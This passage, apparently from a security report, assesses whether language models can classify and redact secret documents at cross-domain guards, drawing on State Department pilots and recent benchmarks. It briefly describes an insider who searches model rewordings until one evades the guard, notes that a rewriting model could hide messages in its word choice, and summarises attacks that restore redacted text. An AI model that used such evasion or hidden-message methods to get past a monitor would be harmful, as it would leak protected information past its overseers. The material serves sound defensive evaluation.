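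In 2012 Heckman and colleagues wrote that word searches and sanitising often need a human reviewer, because in many cases an algorithm can't reliably determine that data contains nothing sensitive. Language models may be much better at this than earlier algorithms, and measuring their accuracy can show by how much, but better accuracy still wouldn't give the evaluator a statement to prove.

### Repeatability and verifiability

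"Deterministic" means only that a filter always gives the same output for the same input. A filter that releases documents with an even number of letters and holds the rest is deterministic, a few lines long and easy to verify, but it would release about half of all secrets. If the tug filter waited a random number of seconds before each release, to make its timing less informative, its behaviour would vary between runs, yet engineers could still prove that it releases only permitted messages.

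Evaluators have reason to want a filter to be both repeatable and verifiable. If it is repeatable, engineers can reproduce a laboratory failure when they investigate it, and the filter in the field behaves like the one evaluators tested. If it is verifiable, evaluators can extend their conclusions to inputs that nobody tested.

Language models often fail even the simpler requirement. A model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and many systems then pick one partly at random. Operators can make the system always pick the most probable token instead, but the answers may still vary because of how the arithmetic is done.

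Computers round the results when they add numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time and ends at 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101. A language model does billions of additions, and a tiny difference can decide which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks higher.

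Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced much of the remaining variation to this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch. Batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The lab asked an open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses shared their first 102 tokens. After that, most gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, and eight gave New York City.

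In a guard, the decision on the Port Callan report could therefore depend on how many other reports arrive in the same second. A classifier with a hold threshold of 0.05 has the same problem if a paragraph scores just above the threshold in one batch and just below it in another.

The researchers rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test with a smaller model. A guard could also run its model on a dedicated machine, one item at a time, with fixed hardware and software. The objection that language models are inherently random is therefore weak.

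Even if a model is repeatable, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't fully specify it in the sense an evaluator needs. They determine every answer the model gives, but the evaluator needs a separate description of what it should compute, and no such description exists for prose.

Engineers could still prove some useful properties. For example, they could verify a short program around the model that accepts only the answers "hold" and "pass" and treats anything else as "hold". Proof methods for neural networks also exist, but they mostly show that very small numerical changes to an input don't change the output. Such proofs wouldn't cover an officer replacing "the sensors are out of order" with "nothing can hear a ship pass", which reveals nearly the same secret but changes the input a lot.

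### How many tests would be enough?

Without a specification, evaluators can still test the model on documents whose correct treatment they know. If it makes no errors, they can make a statistical claim about its error rate, and the claim is stronger the more documents they tested.

Let p be the probability that the model releases an item that it should hold. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a single false release is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

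(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record over n trials would happen less than 5% of the time.

The next table applies the rule to a guard whose high side submits 100 forbidden items a day, through error or malice. It assumes an expert needs one minute to confirm the right answer for each test item.

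| Clean trials | Upper bound on false releases | Most false releases to expect | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 365 a year | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 37 a year | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 a year | 500 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 27 years | 50,000 hours |

A large agency could establish a bound of 1 in 10,000, but a bound of 1 in a million would take one expert about 25 working years. Both figures assume no false releases. A single false release raises the bound to about 4.7/n for n trials, so the agency would need about 47,000 trials to establish 1 in 10,000.

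Only forbidden items count as trials, because releasing a document that policy allows is not a false release. The items must also be independent, so 30,000 variations on thirty reports don't count as 30,000 trials. Running the same item repeatedly doesn't help either, and if the model is repeatable, the second run adds no information.

Mistakes in the test labels also make false releases harder to count. If one "secret" paragraph in a thousand is really unclassified, a set of 30,000 contains about thirty that a good model should pass. Each of these looks like a false release until an expert checks it. The opposite mistake is harder to find, because if the label and the model both wrongly call a secret paragraph unclassified, nobody has a reason to check it.

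The bound doesn't hold against **an attacker who chooses the input**, because it assumes items drawn at random from the same kind of traffic as the test. Suppose the model passes only one in 10,000 rewordings of the sensor report, and an insider has a copy of the model that checks one rewording per second. The insider will need about 10,000 seconds on average, less than three hours, to find one that passes, and can then send only that version to the guard. A repeatable model helps the evaluator, but it will also pass that version every time.

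This insider resembles the fully informed adversary in the Air Force Research Laboratory's 2020 call. The tug filter withstands such an adversary because its proof covers all inputs, including those the adversary chooses. Evaluators should hire people to attack the model, but one team's failure doesn't measure what a better team could do.

A new version of the model needs fresh testing even if nobody is attacking it, because the 30,000 clean trials were evidence about only one set of weights. When a conventional guard is updated, a delta assessment can concentrate on the parts that changed. Retraining a model may change every weight, so testers can't safely skip any part of it.

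Heckman and colleagues proposed dividing a guard into modules with firm boundaries, so that changing one doesn't require re-evaluating the others. If one module were a language model, the tug filter next to it could keep its approval when the model changed, but the model itself would still need its full set of trials. Developers also couldn't simply reuse the old test items if they had studied the model's mistakes on them while training its successor, because the new model might do better on those items than on fresh ones.

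An agency could freeze the model to avoid these problems, but a generative model needs new instructions whenever classification guides change. Those instructions can change its answers to any document, even if the weights stay the same. Security patches to the surrounding software may also change the order in which the model's numbers are added, pushing a borderline score across the threshold. Freezing the model also gives an attacker more time to study it.

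### Word lists and people also make mistakes

Supporters of language models have a good reply to much of this, because nobody has proved that a dirty word list catches secrets. A proof can only show that the guard holds every item containing a listed word, and the line about ships that nothing can hear would pass even a perfectly verified list. Human reviewers have no specification either, and no laboratory runs 30,000 trials on a reviewer before letting them approve releases. It seems unfair to hold a model to a standard that neither word lists nor human reviewers can meet.

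The reply is correct about meaning, because guard evaluation has never shown that a filter understands prose. It has shown that the filter's mechanism works as described, and guards have often relied on human reviewers for the remaining judgements. A model that would replace the reviewer should be compared with the reviewer's mistakes, not with the proof that a word list works. The model has an advantage over the reviewer because it doesn't get tired and an agency can test it on far more documents than a person could read.

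But the errors differ in kind. An administrator can read a word list and predict what it will miss. A human reviewer's mistakes are less predictable, but they are also harder for an attacker to find in advance, because the attacker can't test ten thousand rewordings on the reviewer overnight, as they could with a copy of a model. Reviewers at different guards will also make different mistakes, whereas if a hundred guards run the same model, one successful wording may get past all of them.

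The reply also supports some uses of a model better than others. If a model can only add holds to those the existing filters impose, its mistakes can't release anything, and evaluators have less reason to demand proof. If the model's answer can release an item, an agency would at least have to compare the model with its reviewers on the same documents. Some of those documents should come from people trying to get a secret past both.

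## How accurately can language models judge a document's classification?

The best published system correctly labels about nine in ten leaked diplomatic cables as sensitive or non-sensitive, and the US State Department has claimed at least 97% agreement with its own reviewers on older cables. The number of secrets a guard would let through depends on how rare secrets are in the traffic and on whether the model's errors are mostly on sensitive or non-sensitive items, so neither figure measures it. No public study appears to have tested a model on the traffic of a working guard.

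### What 97% would mean at a guard

Suppose 10,000 items reach a guard, of which 100 are forbidden and must be held. A model classifies 97% of the forbidden items and 97% of the permitted items correctly. It holds 97 of the forbidden items and releases 3. It also holds 3% of the 9,900 permitted items, which is 297. Staff must then review 394 held items, of which only about a quarter are forbidden. If 10,000 items are one day's traffic, the guard releases about 1,100 forbidden items a year.

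A model with the same accuracy could do far worse, because accuracy counts both kinds of error together.

| Filter | False releases | False holds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases everything | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Is right about 97% of each kind | 3 | 297 | 97% |
| Releases every secret and holds 200 permitted items | 100 | 200 | 97% |
| Holds everything | 0 | 9,900 | 1% |

Accuracy can also be misleading for archives. If 2% of old records must stay secret, a program that releases every record without analyzing its text is 98% accurate.

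Recall and precision are more useful measures. Recall is the share of sensitive documents that the model catches, so a recall of 97% means that it misses 3 in 100. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are sensitive. In the example, precision is only 25% despite the 97% accuracy, because permitted documents are far more common than sensitive ones.

### The first military studies

Researchers studied this problem well before ChatGPT. In *Automatic Security Classification by Machine Learning for Cross-Domain Information Exchange* (2015), Hammer, Kongsgård and colleagues noted that most data on a defence network has no label. They trained software to classify text by topic and called the results promising, but presented the software as an aid for people who assign labels. Canadian defence researchers also studied how to judge the sensitivity of text, and Richter and Wrona studied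 NATO documents as part of their work on an Information Clearing House.

Souza, Coelho, Shah and Connelly analysed nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s to find out what makes a record likely to be classified, according to their abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Automatically Identifying Government Secrets*. International negotiations and military operations were among the features they found. Topic is a useful clue, but it can't distinguish between the two Port Callan messages about the north channel.

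### The State Department pilot

The most detailed official figures come from the State Department, which must review its classified cables when they are 25 years old. A reviewer either declassifies a cable or exempts it, which keeps it secret for longer. From October 2022 to January 2023, the department tested whether software could learn to make the same choice.

Jeffery Charlston, who ran the review division, described the method in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). Data scientists trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. They then compared its answers with the decisions reviewers had made in 2022 about cables from 1997.

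The model gives each cable a score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means the cable resembles those that reviewers declassified, and a score near 1 means it resembles those they exempted. In the 1997 test, the department counted scores below 0.01 as "declassify" and scores above 0.90 as "exempt", and left the rest to human reviewers.

The State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), a set of slides, calls the model "discriminative", meaning that it sorts texts into categories rather than generating text, and contrasts it with ChatGPT. The public descriptions don't name its architecture. The pilot is therefore evidence about what a text classifier can learn from past decisions, but only indirect evidence about large language models.

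The slides give these results for 78,023 cables. The last column is partly calculated from the department's statement that reviewers had exempted 3.47% of the whole set, or about 2,700 cables.

| Model's answer | Cables | Reviewers had agreed | Reviewers had disagreed | Share that reviewers had exempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 | 0.7% |
| No decision | 28,433 | | | about 6% |
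| Exempt | 883 | 719 | 164 | 81% |

The department reported that the model was 98.97% accurate on the 49,590 cables for which it gave an answer. Declassifying all of those cables would have scored 97.85%, so the model's advantage was about one percentage point. The department instead compared the model's accuracy with 96.53%, the score for declassifying every cable, including the difficult ones the model left to people.

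The model's errors look more serious as a share of the cables that reviewers had exempted from declassification. It gave an answer on 1,065 of these and marked 346 of them, almost a third, for declassification. Counting those it left to people, it would have released about 13% of all exempt cables.

Still, the model was good at prioritizing cables for review. Exempt cables were about eight times as common among those it left undecided as among those it marked for declassification, so reviewers could focus on the group that held most of the secrets. This is useful in an archive, but a guard that released everything in the "declassify" group would leak far too much.

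Officials usually gave the public a single figure for the accuracy of the State Department's model. Graviss (2023), in *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer (CDAO)*, told senators that the model had been "over 97 percent accurate" in testing. The slides also quote a department report that puts agreement with human reviews at 97% to 99%. According to Federal News Network, Eric Stein, the official in charge of the department's records, called the model 97% as accurate as humans and said that some of the remaining 3% were problems with the data.

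All these accuracy claims are based on agreement with earlier reviewers. If a reviewer declassified a cable by mistake and the model did the same, the test counted the model's answer as correct. The department had no separate list of cables whose release would do harm, and such a list would be hard to make.

### What happened when the department used it

In 2023 the department used the model on 121,536 cables from 1998. Reviewers agreed with the model's decision on 99.9% of a sample of 1,587 cables it had marked for declassification, and on 86.9% of the 1,427 it had marked as exempt, according to a poster by Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024) in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*. After the data scientists retrained the model on the reviewers' answers, it marked 91% of all the cables for declassification and 1% as exempt, and left only 8% undecided.

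In a second check, reviewers agreed with 99.5% of 2,037 proposed declassifications but only 58.1% of 405 proposed exemptions, for which the team had expected 85% agreement. The team traced the gap to reviewers misreading the guidance, and reports that explaining the policy again resolved it.

Reviewers read every cable that the model exempted or left undecided, but only a random sample of those it marked for declassification. The department accepted the model's answer for 80% of the cables, and no State Department reviewer made an individual decision on most of them. The department did have further checks for highly sensitive material, and other agencies could still object to the release of their information.

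The 99.5% agreement could still mean many mistakes, because the group was so large. If reviewers would have objected to 0.5% of all the cables marked for declassification, they would have objected to about 550. The department exempted about 2% of the year's cables, or roughly 2,400, so declassifying everything would have been about 98% accurate. Stehle and colleagues put the overall accuracy at 99%, plus or minus one point, which places 98% at the bottom of that range.

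The State Department had run 450,000 cables through the model by June 2024, according to its *AI Pilot Results* (2024). At a vendor-sponsored panel in 2026, a department official said that the department's AI tools review cables faster and more consistently than a human team. Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records*, which reported the remark, gives no new error rates. Consistency benefits a reviewer's office, but it does not establish accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

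### When the text contains the answer

A model can score well without learning anything about secrecy if its test documents still contain their classification markings. Researchers call this **label leakage**. For example, the sensor paragraph in the Port Callan report begins with (S). If a developer deletes the heading "SECRET" but leaves the paragraph markings, a program that searches for "(S)" will classify the report correctly. The same program will miss the secret paragraph if an officer copies it without its marking.

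Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, studied the problem in State Department cables published by WikiLeaks. They removed three kinds of clue:

- letters at the start of a paragraph, such as (C) or (S)
- phrases in the text that give its classification, such as "this cable is classified SECRET"
- standard notices about who may receive the cable

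They left ordinary uses of the same words alone, for example in a cable about a confidentiality agreement.

A simple program that weighs how often each word occurs scored 99.0% on the raw cables and 86.26% on the cleaned set. Zainab and colleagues attribute the drop to leakage, meaning clues in the raw text that give away the classification. They also selected the cleaned cables to balance the two classes, which may explain some of the drop. But a word-counting program that scores 99% on this task is almost certainly relying on such clues, and the team found no earlier study of these cables that described removing them.

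Their cleaned set, Strategic 16K, has 16,000 cables with the classifications that officials originally gave them. The team grouped seven markings into two classes, "sensitive" for everything from Limited Official Use to Secret and "non-sensitive" for unclassified cables, including those marked For Official Use Only. A guard between a secret and a confidential network would need a finer division.

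BERT, a small language model from 2018 that the team trained further on the cables, was the best of six models. It reached 89.14% accuracy and caught 86.66% of the sensitive cables, missing about 1,100 of 8,387. The word-counting program caught almost as many (86.41%), so BERT's advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms.

Length could be another shortcut. The median sensitive cable has 276 words, and the median non-sensitive one has 64. Zainab and colleagues report that a classifier using length alone did much worse than the other models, but they don't give its score. A model that reads the text could still use length as one clue among several, and that clue would be misleading when an officer writes a short secret message, which is easy to do.

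### Several small models working together

In September 2026 the same team published a more elaborate system in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The earlier models read only the first 256 tokens of a cable, so the new system was designed to read the end as well. Two language models of BERT's size process the beginning, and a third component learns how much to rely on each. One of the two language models also reads the end. The system then combines the results over up to three rounds.

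The paper calls these components agents, but most of them only pass numbers to each other. A small generative model runs only when the cable is long and the main classifier disagrees with a separate check of the whole text, which happened for 289 of the 16,000 cables.

| System | Accuracy | Sensitive cables caught | Flagged cables that were sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.14% | 86.66% | 92.21% |
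| BERT, trained to avoid misses | 88.98% | 90.27% | 88.98% |
| Multi-agent system without the generative model | 90.72% | 92.01% | 90.46% |
| Full system | 91.32% | 93.54% | 90.27% |

A much simpler change achieves a good part of the improvement in recall. When the team penalised errors on sensitive cables 1.6 times as heavily during training, BERT alone caught 90.27% of those cables. The complex system still did better on every measure, but its lead over this version of BERT was smaller than its lead over ordinary BERT.

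Some leakage may also remain. The researchers had the model read the end of each cable partly because they had noticed that "classification rationale" tends to appear near the beginning and end. An explanation of why a cable is classified would reveal the answer as surely as (S) does. Such explanations probably don't account for most of the gain, because a version that read only the first 512 tokens still caught 91.46% of the sensitive cables. Rerunning the test without them could settle the matter.

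Given its error rates, the full system would falsely release about 6 secrets and falsely hold about 1,100 permitted items at the guard with 10,000 items and 100 secrets. BERT would falsely release about 13 secrets and falsely hold about 800 permitted items. Only about 8% of the full system's flags would be right at the guard, compared with 90% in the benchmark, because more than half of the benchmark's cables were sensitive.

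An administrator could lower the threshold to catch more secrets, but that would work well only if the model's mistakes tended to have uncertain scores. The main classifier gave many wrong answers with high confidence, often between 0.9 and 0.98, the same range as many of its right answers. A reviewer who saw only the cables with uncertain scores would miss these errors.

The generative model corrected 90 of the main classifier's answers and changed 6 from right to wrong, but only when the system showed it the relevant passage from the cable. Two other versions gave it a few worked examples instead, and it classified 39.67% and 11.50% of the disputed cables correctly. Both results are below the 50% expected from random guessing, though these were hard cases.

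### Top Secret documents and a tuned local model

Most guards need to distinguish more than two classes. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 technical report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton tried to tell several levels apart, including unclassified, secret and top secret. Their documents came from a collection of declassified government records, and many contained scanning errors.

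The best model was DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. It recognised a little over 70% of the Top Secret documents, which were a small minority of the set. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but recognised fewer of the Top Secret documents. DeBERTa's average score across the classification levels, with each level weighted equally, was 0.75 out of 1.

If DeBERTa rated a Top Secret document as Secret, a guard that relied on it could release the document to a Secret network. This could put up to 30% of Top Secret documents at risk. Gelbard and Hamilton warn that their training set was small and the human labels were uncertain. They also say they had to address leakage.

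A much larger model did better on an easier test. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, presents TorchSight, a free program that runs on an organisation's own computers, so documents don't have to leave them. Dobrovolskyi trained Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, further on 78,358 examples, more than half of them written by GPT-4.

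TorchSight sorts documents into seven categories: credentials, personal data, financial, medical, confidential, malicious and safe. It classified 95.0% of 1,000 synthetic documents correctly. A set of 48 regular expressions, which are text patterns that a guard can check exactly, scored 52.7%.

The gap was widest for the 100 confidential documents, a category that includes military orders and intelligence reports. TorchSight recognised all of them, while the patterns matched none. But the patterns covered things like passwords, card numbers and known attack code. They did not include code names or classification markings, so this was not a test against a guard's dirty word list. Dobrovolskyi gives "TOP SECRET markings" as an example of confidential content, and a word list would find those. Such markings also raise the problem of leakage again, because TorchSight may have used them to recognise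 some documents.

Even a perfect score on 100 documents is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three. Dobrovolskyi also tested the model on 500 documents from public collections, where it scored 93.8%, but none were in the confidential category. Two people relabelled a sample of 200 documents from both tests and kept 195, on which the model's accuracy was 90.8%. Dobrovolskyi developed the program, the training data and the main test himself, and he acknowledges that the synthetic training and test documents may resemble each other.

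He also compared TorchSight with general models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which scored between 75.4% and 79.9%. These models had to use instructions written for TorchSight. They all date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Claude Opus 4 put only 61 of the 100 confidential documents in the right category, while GPT-5 got them all right. But a wrong category doesn't always lead to a false release, because a guard would presumably still hold a military order that the model had filed under personal data.

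Today's best models may well do better than any system described here, but nobody appears to have published a test of this. The TorchSight test used large generative models but had no official classification labels. The studies that had official labels mostly used small classifiers. The clearest result for a generative model on official labels comes from the 289 disputed cables.

### What the labels leave out

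**Reviewers disagree.** When State Department reviewers misread their guidance, they rejected about 170 of the model's 405 exemptions in the second check. A benchmark built from their first answers would have counted all of these as the model's errors. Labels can also be too strict. Officials often overclassify, and a model trained on their markings will learn to do the same. A test scored against those markings will count the model's overclassification as correct.

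A better test would have several experts label each document independently and would report how often they agreed. If two experts agree on only 90% of documents, a model that agrees with one of them 97% of the time may have learned that person's habits. The experts would also need to discuss the documents they disagreed on, since in some cases only one of them may have understood the document.

**Old cables differ from live traffic.** The State Department began with cables because they have a uniform format and many past decisions to learn from. In its slides, the team reported difficulties when it introduced new kinds of data. A guard may have to inspect chat messages, tables and hurried notes full of abbreviations. An attacker might also reword a document to get it past the guard's classifier, which no one had done to the old cables.

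The State Department's decisions also differ from a guard's because its reviewers judged whether a cable still needed protection after 25 years. By then, few people would care about the state of Port Callan's sensors. A model trained on such decisions could learn to treat reports of broken sensors as harmless, and at a guard it would release them while they were still sensitive.

The cables in Strategic 16K carry the markings that officials gave them when they wrote them, so they match a guard's task more closely. But the cables have been public for years, and a large model's training data may include them or news reports about them. The model could then recognise a famous cable without being able to judge a new one. Declassified collections also leave out whatever is still secret.

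**Classification guides change.** A subject may become sensitive overnight when an operation begins and stop being sensitive once a minister announces it. The State Department retrained its model on a new sample of 1998 cables partly because concerns in 2023 differed from those in earlier reviews.

A generative model could instead read the current guide along with the document, and Gelbard and Hamilton recommend researching this. To test whether a model follows the guide, researchers would need the same documents with two versions of a guide and the correct answers under each. A model that gave the same answer under both versions when the correct answers differed would be relying on what it learned in training. None of the datasets described here appears to allow such a test.

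### Harmless alone, classified together

Some secrets aren't in any single document. Under American rules, an official may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. This is called **classification by compilation**. Suppose three unclassified messages leave the naval office at Port Callan in one week:

- On Monday, the office asks the ferry company to keep the main quay clear on Thursday night.
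- On Tuesday, it orders fresh bread for 300 people for Friday morning.
- On Wednesday, it asks a local firm for an interpreter who speaks the language of an allied country.

A person who reads all three messages can guess that an allied warship will arrive on Thursday night. The visit is secret, but a model that judges each message separately would correctly call each one harmless, so even perfect accuracy on single documents wouldn't prevent this leak.

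The guard could give the model a record of everything it had released before, and the model would then have to look for messages that are revealing in combination. A thousand released messages contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The model wouldn't need to check these one by one, since it could read many messages at once and might notice the pattern. But the revealing items may have been released months apart or through different guards, and the reader on the low side may have found one of them in a newspaper.

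Even a model that noticed the pattern could act only on the current message. By Wednesday the first two messages have gone out, so the guard would have to hold a request for an interpreter, which nobody would normally consider secret. If the office had sent the messages in reverse order, the guard would have to hold the one about the quay. Whether to release a message therefore depends on what has already gone out, which a fixed label on each document can't reflect.

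The datasets described here label one document at a time, so their accuracy figures don't measure how well a model detects a secret revealed over several messages. A suitable benchmark would need whole sequences of messages, each labelled by an expert with the point where the secret came out. Experts might find this harder than classifying a single document, because they would have to decide how much the reader already knew.

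## Can a language model redact or rewrite text so that it is safe to release?

Language models can remove much of the sensitive information from a text, but no public test appears to show that they do so well enough for a guard to release the result unchecked. In the test closest to a guard's task, the most thorough model left about a fifth of the sensitive facts recoverable and lost more than 60% of the harmless ones. A model that writes new text can also invent facts, repeat secrets from other documents, or hide a message in its choice of words. If the model only deletes passages, ordinary software can confirm that it has added nothing.

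### Two ways to clean one report

In **span redaction**, the model marks passages (spans) and ordinary code deletes them, so the model writes none of the released text. In **rewriting**, the model reads the original and writes a new, less sensitive version.

Suppose the Port Callan report has lost its paragraph markings and the guard has to produce a version for the relief agency. A correct redaction keeps the first two sentences and deletes the other three. But a model that looks mainly for names and technical terms might leave this behind:

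> A source in the harbour master's office, [removed], reports that the [removed] in the north channel have been out of order since 28 February.

The code name is gone, but an enemy now knows which office to search for the source. The second gap isn't hard to fill either, since few things in a channel would both interest a spy and be "out of order".

A rewriter might produce this instead:

> Ferries are using the main quay at Port Callan again. Fishing boats must keep out of the north channel until technicians finish work on the equipment there at the end of April.

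This reads better, and it would pass a check against a dirty word list. But "the equipment there" still gives away part of the secret in vaguer words. The model also made up the technicians and the date the work would end, neither of which was in the original.

Some redaction tools generate a new copy of the text instead of deleting parts of the original. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the IT company Mphasis in which users state in ordinary language what is sensitive. A small language model applies these rules and explains each redaction. This would suit classification guides, which officials also write in ordinary language. But because the model writes out the whole text, it could also change a sentence it was supposed to leave alone. A guard could avoid this by having the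 model return only positions, such as "characters 310 to 321", and having code delete those characters from the original.

### Why 99% recall is not enough

Redaction tools are usually scored on recall, the share of sensitive spans they remove. If a long report has 200 sensitive spans and the tool removes 99% of them, two remain, and one of them could be COPPER WREN. If the tool has an independent 99% chance of removing each span, its chance of removing all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For a 95% chance of removing them all, it would need a recall of about 99.97%.

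Real errors aren't independent, because a tool that misses an odd spelling once will probably miss it again, but the risk of missing at least one span still grows quickly with the number of spans. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, tested tools that remove personal data. One tool, which swaps words for similar ones, missed 33% of identifiers such as phone numbers when each text contained one. When each text contained five, it missed at least one in 94% of cases. If its errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 86%.

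Recall also depends on what the tester counts. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes token recall, which counts masked words, from entity recall, which counts a person or thing as protected only if the tool masks every mention of it. If a report names COPPER WREN four times and the tool deletes three of them, token recall for the name is 75%, but entity recall is zero because a reader can still learn the name from the remaining mention.

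Some spans also matter more than others, so *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) weights each term by how much its disclosure would reveal. In the Port Callan report, the source's name should count for far more than the request for a second tanker.

A tool can remove every identifying word by deleting the whole report, so testers must also measure how much useful text survives. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine tools on 3,650 records from a British hospital group. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, removed 99.0% of the identifying words, but only 7.7% of what it removed was identifying. It often deleted diagnoses and symptoms. The best tool overall, a Microsoft service built for de-identification, removed 95.0% of the identifying words, and 92.8% of what it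 removed was identifying.

Two clinicians who marked the same records agreed with each other more closely than any tool agreed with the final answers. They disagreed only when one of them had overlooked something. The language models in this test are old. GPT-4, the best of them, did much worse on free-form X-ray reports than on pathology reports that follow a template.

### Scoring facts instead of words

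Deleting words is only useful if it stops a reader from learning the secret. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested this in *RedacBench*. They collected 514 texts, including 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. With a model's help, two experts broke the texts into 8,053 short statements that a reader could infer from them. They also wrote 187 policies and recorded which statements each policy forbids. One policy protects classified information on military, governmental and diplomatic matters.

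Eleven models then redacted the texts, and a separate model judged whether a reader could still infer each statement. The table shows some results. In masking, the tool removes words that match keywords for the policy. In the other runs, the model rewrites the text once or twice.

| Model and method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, masking | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5, one rewrite | 72.3% | 48.7% |
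| GPT-5, two rewrites | 77.1% | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two rewrites | 68.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% |

The last row shows the best result for security. A text with ten sensitive facts would still reveal about two of them, and the relief agency would lose most of the information it was allowed to have. The judging model wrongly counted only 2.62% of removed facts as still present, far too few to explain the gap. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

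Jeon and colleagues also had a small model redact each text piece by piece, without seeing what came later. The share of sensitive facts it removed fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because some sentences are revealing only when combined with a later one. A guard that splits long documents to fit a model's input limit could have the same problem.

### Working out the missing facts

Someone who receives a redacted text can use another model to guess the missing words. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) presents a system that does this one gap at a time. A search program looks for background documents that might help, and a language model uses the best passages to fill the gap. The system adds each guess to the text before moving to the next gap, so a correct guess can help with later ones.

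The attacker exactly restored about 80% of the gaps in Wikipedia biographies when its background documents included the original biography, but fewer than 10% when they didn't. The lower figure is more relevant to a guard, because someone who already has the original doesn't need to restore it.

Related documents can help an attacker restore redacted text. In a test on invented clinical notes, the attacker restored 19% of the gaps using general patient records and 42% when it also had the other unredacted notes, many of them about the same patients. An enemy who has stolen last month's report on Port Callan could use it in the same way.

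The same researchers, Charpentier and Lison (2025), later had a model trained to reason step by step fill the gaps in several different orders, and combined its guesses. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, they report that this method restored 15% of the gaps in European court judgments with general background knowledge, and 57% with the originals available.

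Readers can often infer personal information from a document even after the sensitive words are masked. Oh and colleagues asked a model to infer facts about each person in 675 redacted documents. Even when a tool had masked over 90% of the sensitive spans, it protected as little as 33% of the personal information from inference. Methods that focused on one person left the other people in the document more exposed.

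Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, also gave attackers web search. They had a model write 822 interviews based on public details of real people, without naming them, and asked other models to identify them. They then tested several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one attacker had identified the person. The table gives the share of people the attackers still identified.

| Treatment of the interview | Average of 12 attackers | Strongest attacker |
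|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names, places and similar terms | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Paraphrase the identifying passages | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Delete the identifying passages | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

For the two middle defences, a small model trained on records of earlier attacks chose the passages. Deleting those passages protected people better than paraphrasing them. In RedacBench, rewriting removed far more than masking, but the masking there relied on keywords and missed many sensitive passages. Together, the results suggest that a redactor's main difficulty is finding the right passages, and that deleting them is then safer than rewording them.

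False details protected people about as well as deletion did. Some attackers noticed the contradictions but dismissed them as transcription errors. A guard could hardly use this defence, because it would send the relief agency false information about the port.

A redaction that works today may also fail later, because an enemy can store the redacted report and try again with each new model. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people in the untreated interviews when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95% in its strongest setting.

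### From personal data to state secrets

Most of this research concerns personal data, and so do the pilots that the National Archives (NARA) describes. NARA is testing software that finds and redacts personal information in digitised records, and it plans a similar pilot for freedom-of-information requests. NARA does not mention classified information in either description.

The percentages don't carry over directly. Names, dates and phone numbers have familiar forms, and developers have large collections of labelled examples for training redactors. A fact about harbour sensors has no standard form, so it may be harder for a redactor to recognise.

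On the other hand, Wen and Li chose people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, which made them easier to find than most. A foreign navy couldn't use a web page to confirm that the sensors at Port Callan are broken, but it has its own sources and could test a good guess by sending a small boat through the channel at night. The attacker in these experiments could be weaker or stronger than the one a guard faces, depending on the secret.

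One result from RAT-Bench probably does apply to guards. Krčo and colleagues tested a redactor that repeatedly tries to re-identify the person from its own output and removes the details that made this possible. When they gave it the complete list of 15 kinds of information to protect, and identifiers were written in the usual way, attackers could re-identify only 2% of people. Attackers re-identified 44% when the list contained a random five of the 15.

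At a guard, the classification guide would serve as this list. Some of the guides that the Information Security Oversight Office inspected were incomplete, and even a good redactor could leave many secrets in the text if it worked from such a guide.

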